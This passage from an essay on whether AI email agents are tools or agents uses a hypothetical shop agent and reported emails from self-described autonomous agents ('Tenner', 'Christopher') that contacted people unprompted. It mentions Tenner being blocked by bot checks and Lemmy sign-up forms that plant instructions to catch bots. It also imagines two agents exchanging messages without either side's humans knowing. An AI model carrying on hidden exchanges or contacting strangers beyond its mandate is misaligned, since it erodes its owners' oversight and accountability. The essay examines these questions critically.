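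A systems administrator who commented under Karnofsky's original post said he starts with a program that answers a question. Once it does so reliably, he lets it act, and often he ends up running it in the background so that he has to deal with it as little as possible. He called this path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", and said he still gets surprises after long experience. A shop owner could easily take the same path, first testing the agent in a chat window, then reading its drafts, then letting it send them.

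Ferreira defines an agent more strictly than Karnofsky does, requiring perception, intent, constraints, feedback that changes later behaviour, and some weighing of what matters in the situation. The dealership's agent sends emails, which makes it an agent for Karnofsky, but it may not be one for Ferreira because it has no obvious way to learn from what happens after it sends a reply. Ferreira calls most current systems "reactive" because a request, an event or a schedule activates them, and he wants future ones to decide for themselves whether a situation calls for action.

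Whether to call the shop's agent a tool is partly a choice of words. The word is reasonable if it only means that the agent belongs to the shop and works for it. It is misleading if someone uses it to suggest that the agent is as safe as Google Maps, because the shop's owner has given up most of the conditions that make Google Maps safe. He can restore some of them one at a time without first settling what to call the agent.

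### When the sender is also an AI agent

So far, most messages have come from people. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), published on September 2, reproduces two emails whose senders presented themselves as AI agents. The sender of the first, who signed as Tenner, claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance". According to the email, somebody had given it a server, a budget for using the model, and a digital wallet holding $4.75, with 24 hours to increase that to $10. It also had three rules, which barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, from forging documents or defeating identity checks, and from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

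Tenner wrote that it had set up its own mail server and that other servers had accepted six of its seven messages. The email asked Schneier for nothing and mostly described what had blocked Tenner on other websites, such as tests for telling humans from bots and rules against new accounts.

The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight included instructions in the form to catch bots, such as telling any bot to answer a sum. The email did not name an operator.

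These are the senders' own accounts, and a person could have written either email. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* collects four more, sent between August 31 and September 8, 2026. One came to Kgomo from "Christopher", an agent on iLands, a platform where agents can have their own email addresses and contact people. Christopher criticised the marketing of Caveat, Kgomo's publishing software, and offered to write him a short paper about its competitors. Another went to the philosopher Toby Ord from an agent that described itself as a journalist and said a human reviewed its decisions about publication. Kgomo points out that a human can review what an agent publishes without approving whom it contacts.

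All these messages reached people, who could decide whether to answer. Suppose Christopher had written to the kitchenware shop instead, offering to compare its teapots with those of its competitors. The shop's agent would read the offer and might ask for details. Christopher would reply, and the exchange could continue without the humans on either side knowing about it.

None of the four reasons for trusting a tool would apply to this exchange as they do to a driver with Google Maps. No person decides to ask, reads the answer first or has to spare the time. Asking could still cost the sender money, however. Sending 20,000 copies of one email costs almost nothing, but a sender whose agent composes each message has to pay for a model too. If each tailored email costs the sender $0.10, the same as the shop's run, 20,000 of them cost $2,000. A metered budget like Tenner's would then stop the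 emails when the money ran out, somewhat as human attention limits how many emails people write.

It is harder to decide whether any human initiated the exchange. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, one can trace the requests back to a person. If someone asked Christopher to find customers, and Christopher then asked the shop's agent for something, each agent has a user. But in their medical example, the person's own question is passed along the chain, and the medical agent helps to answer it. Christopher's operator may have wanted only to earn money and may never have heard of the shop.

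Tenner's case allows a stronger argument that a human was behind the message. A rule about what to answer when someone asks whether Tenner is human makes sense only if the operator expected it to deal with people, so the operator foresaw contact with strangers in general. But the operator's goal was to raise a few dollars, which doesn't explain why Tenner sent Schneier an email that asked for no money and discussed the difficulties of declaring itself a bot.

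The recipient may have done more than the operator to bring about the message. Christopher claimed to have found Caveat on Hacker News, a site where programmers share and discuss links. If that is true, a public post about Caveat led to the email, much as an incoming message starts the shop's agent. Whoever wrote the post was addressing other readers and did not intend to start a run.

People on both sides would have authorized the exchange between Christopher and the shop, but none of them would have chosen its time or its words. Microsoft describes event triggers as needing no user message. That description fits the dealership badly, but it would fit this exchange, in which possibly no person wanted anything from the shop in particular.

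Someone is still responsible for the exchange. The rule against borrowing the operator's identity makes it unclear whether Tenner acted on the operator's behalf. If it didn't, it had no principal, and Ferreira would hold Tenner's owner responsible. The owner could presumably shut down the server, which is what a recipient would most want if the emails didn't stop.

Kgomo proposes that an agent that contacts people should provide a verifiable account of its delegation. The account would state that an agent is writing, whose authority it uses, what that authority permits, and how to reach someone who can stop it or answer for it. This would cover the mandate and, in practice, serve much of the purpose of ownership. Senders would need an incentive to provide it. Tenner complained that websites refused it whether or not it admitted to being a bot, which rewards concealment.

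The shop's owner could offer such an incentive by letting his agent answer product questions from agents that identify their principals, and sending the rest to a folder he reads once a week. Traps like those in the Lemmy forms would be a poor substitute, because they would catch not only a careless spammer but also an assistant that a customer had asked to report a cracked lid.
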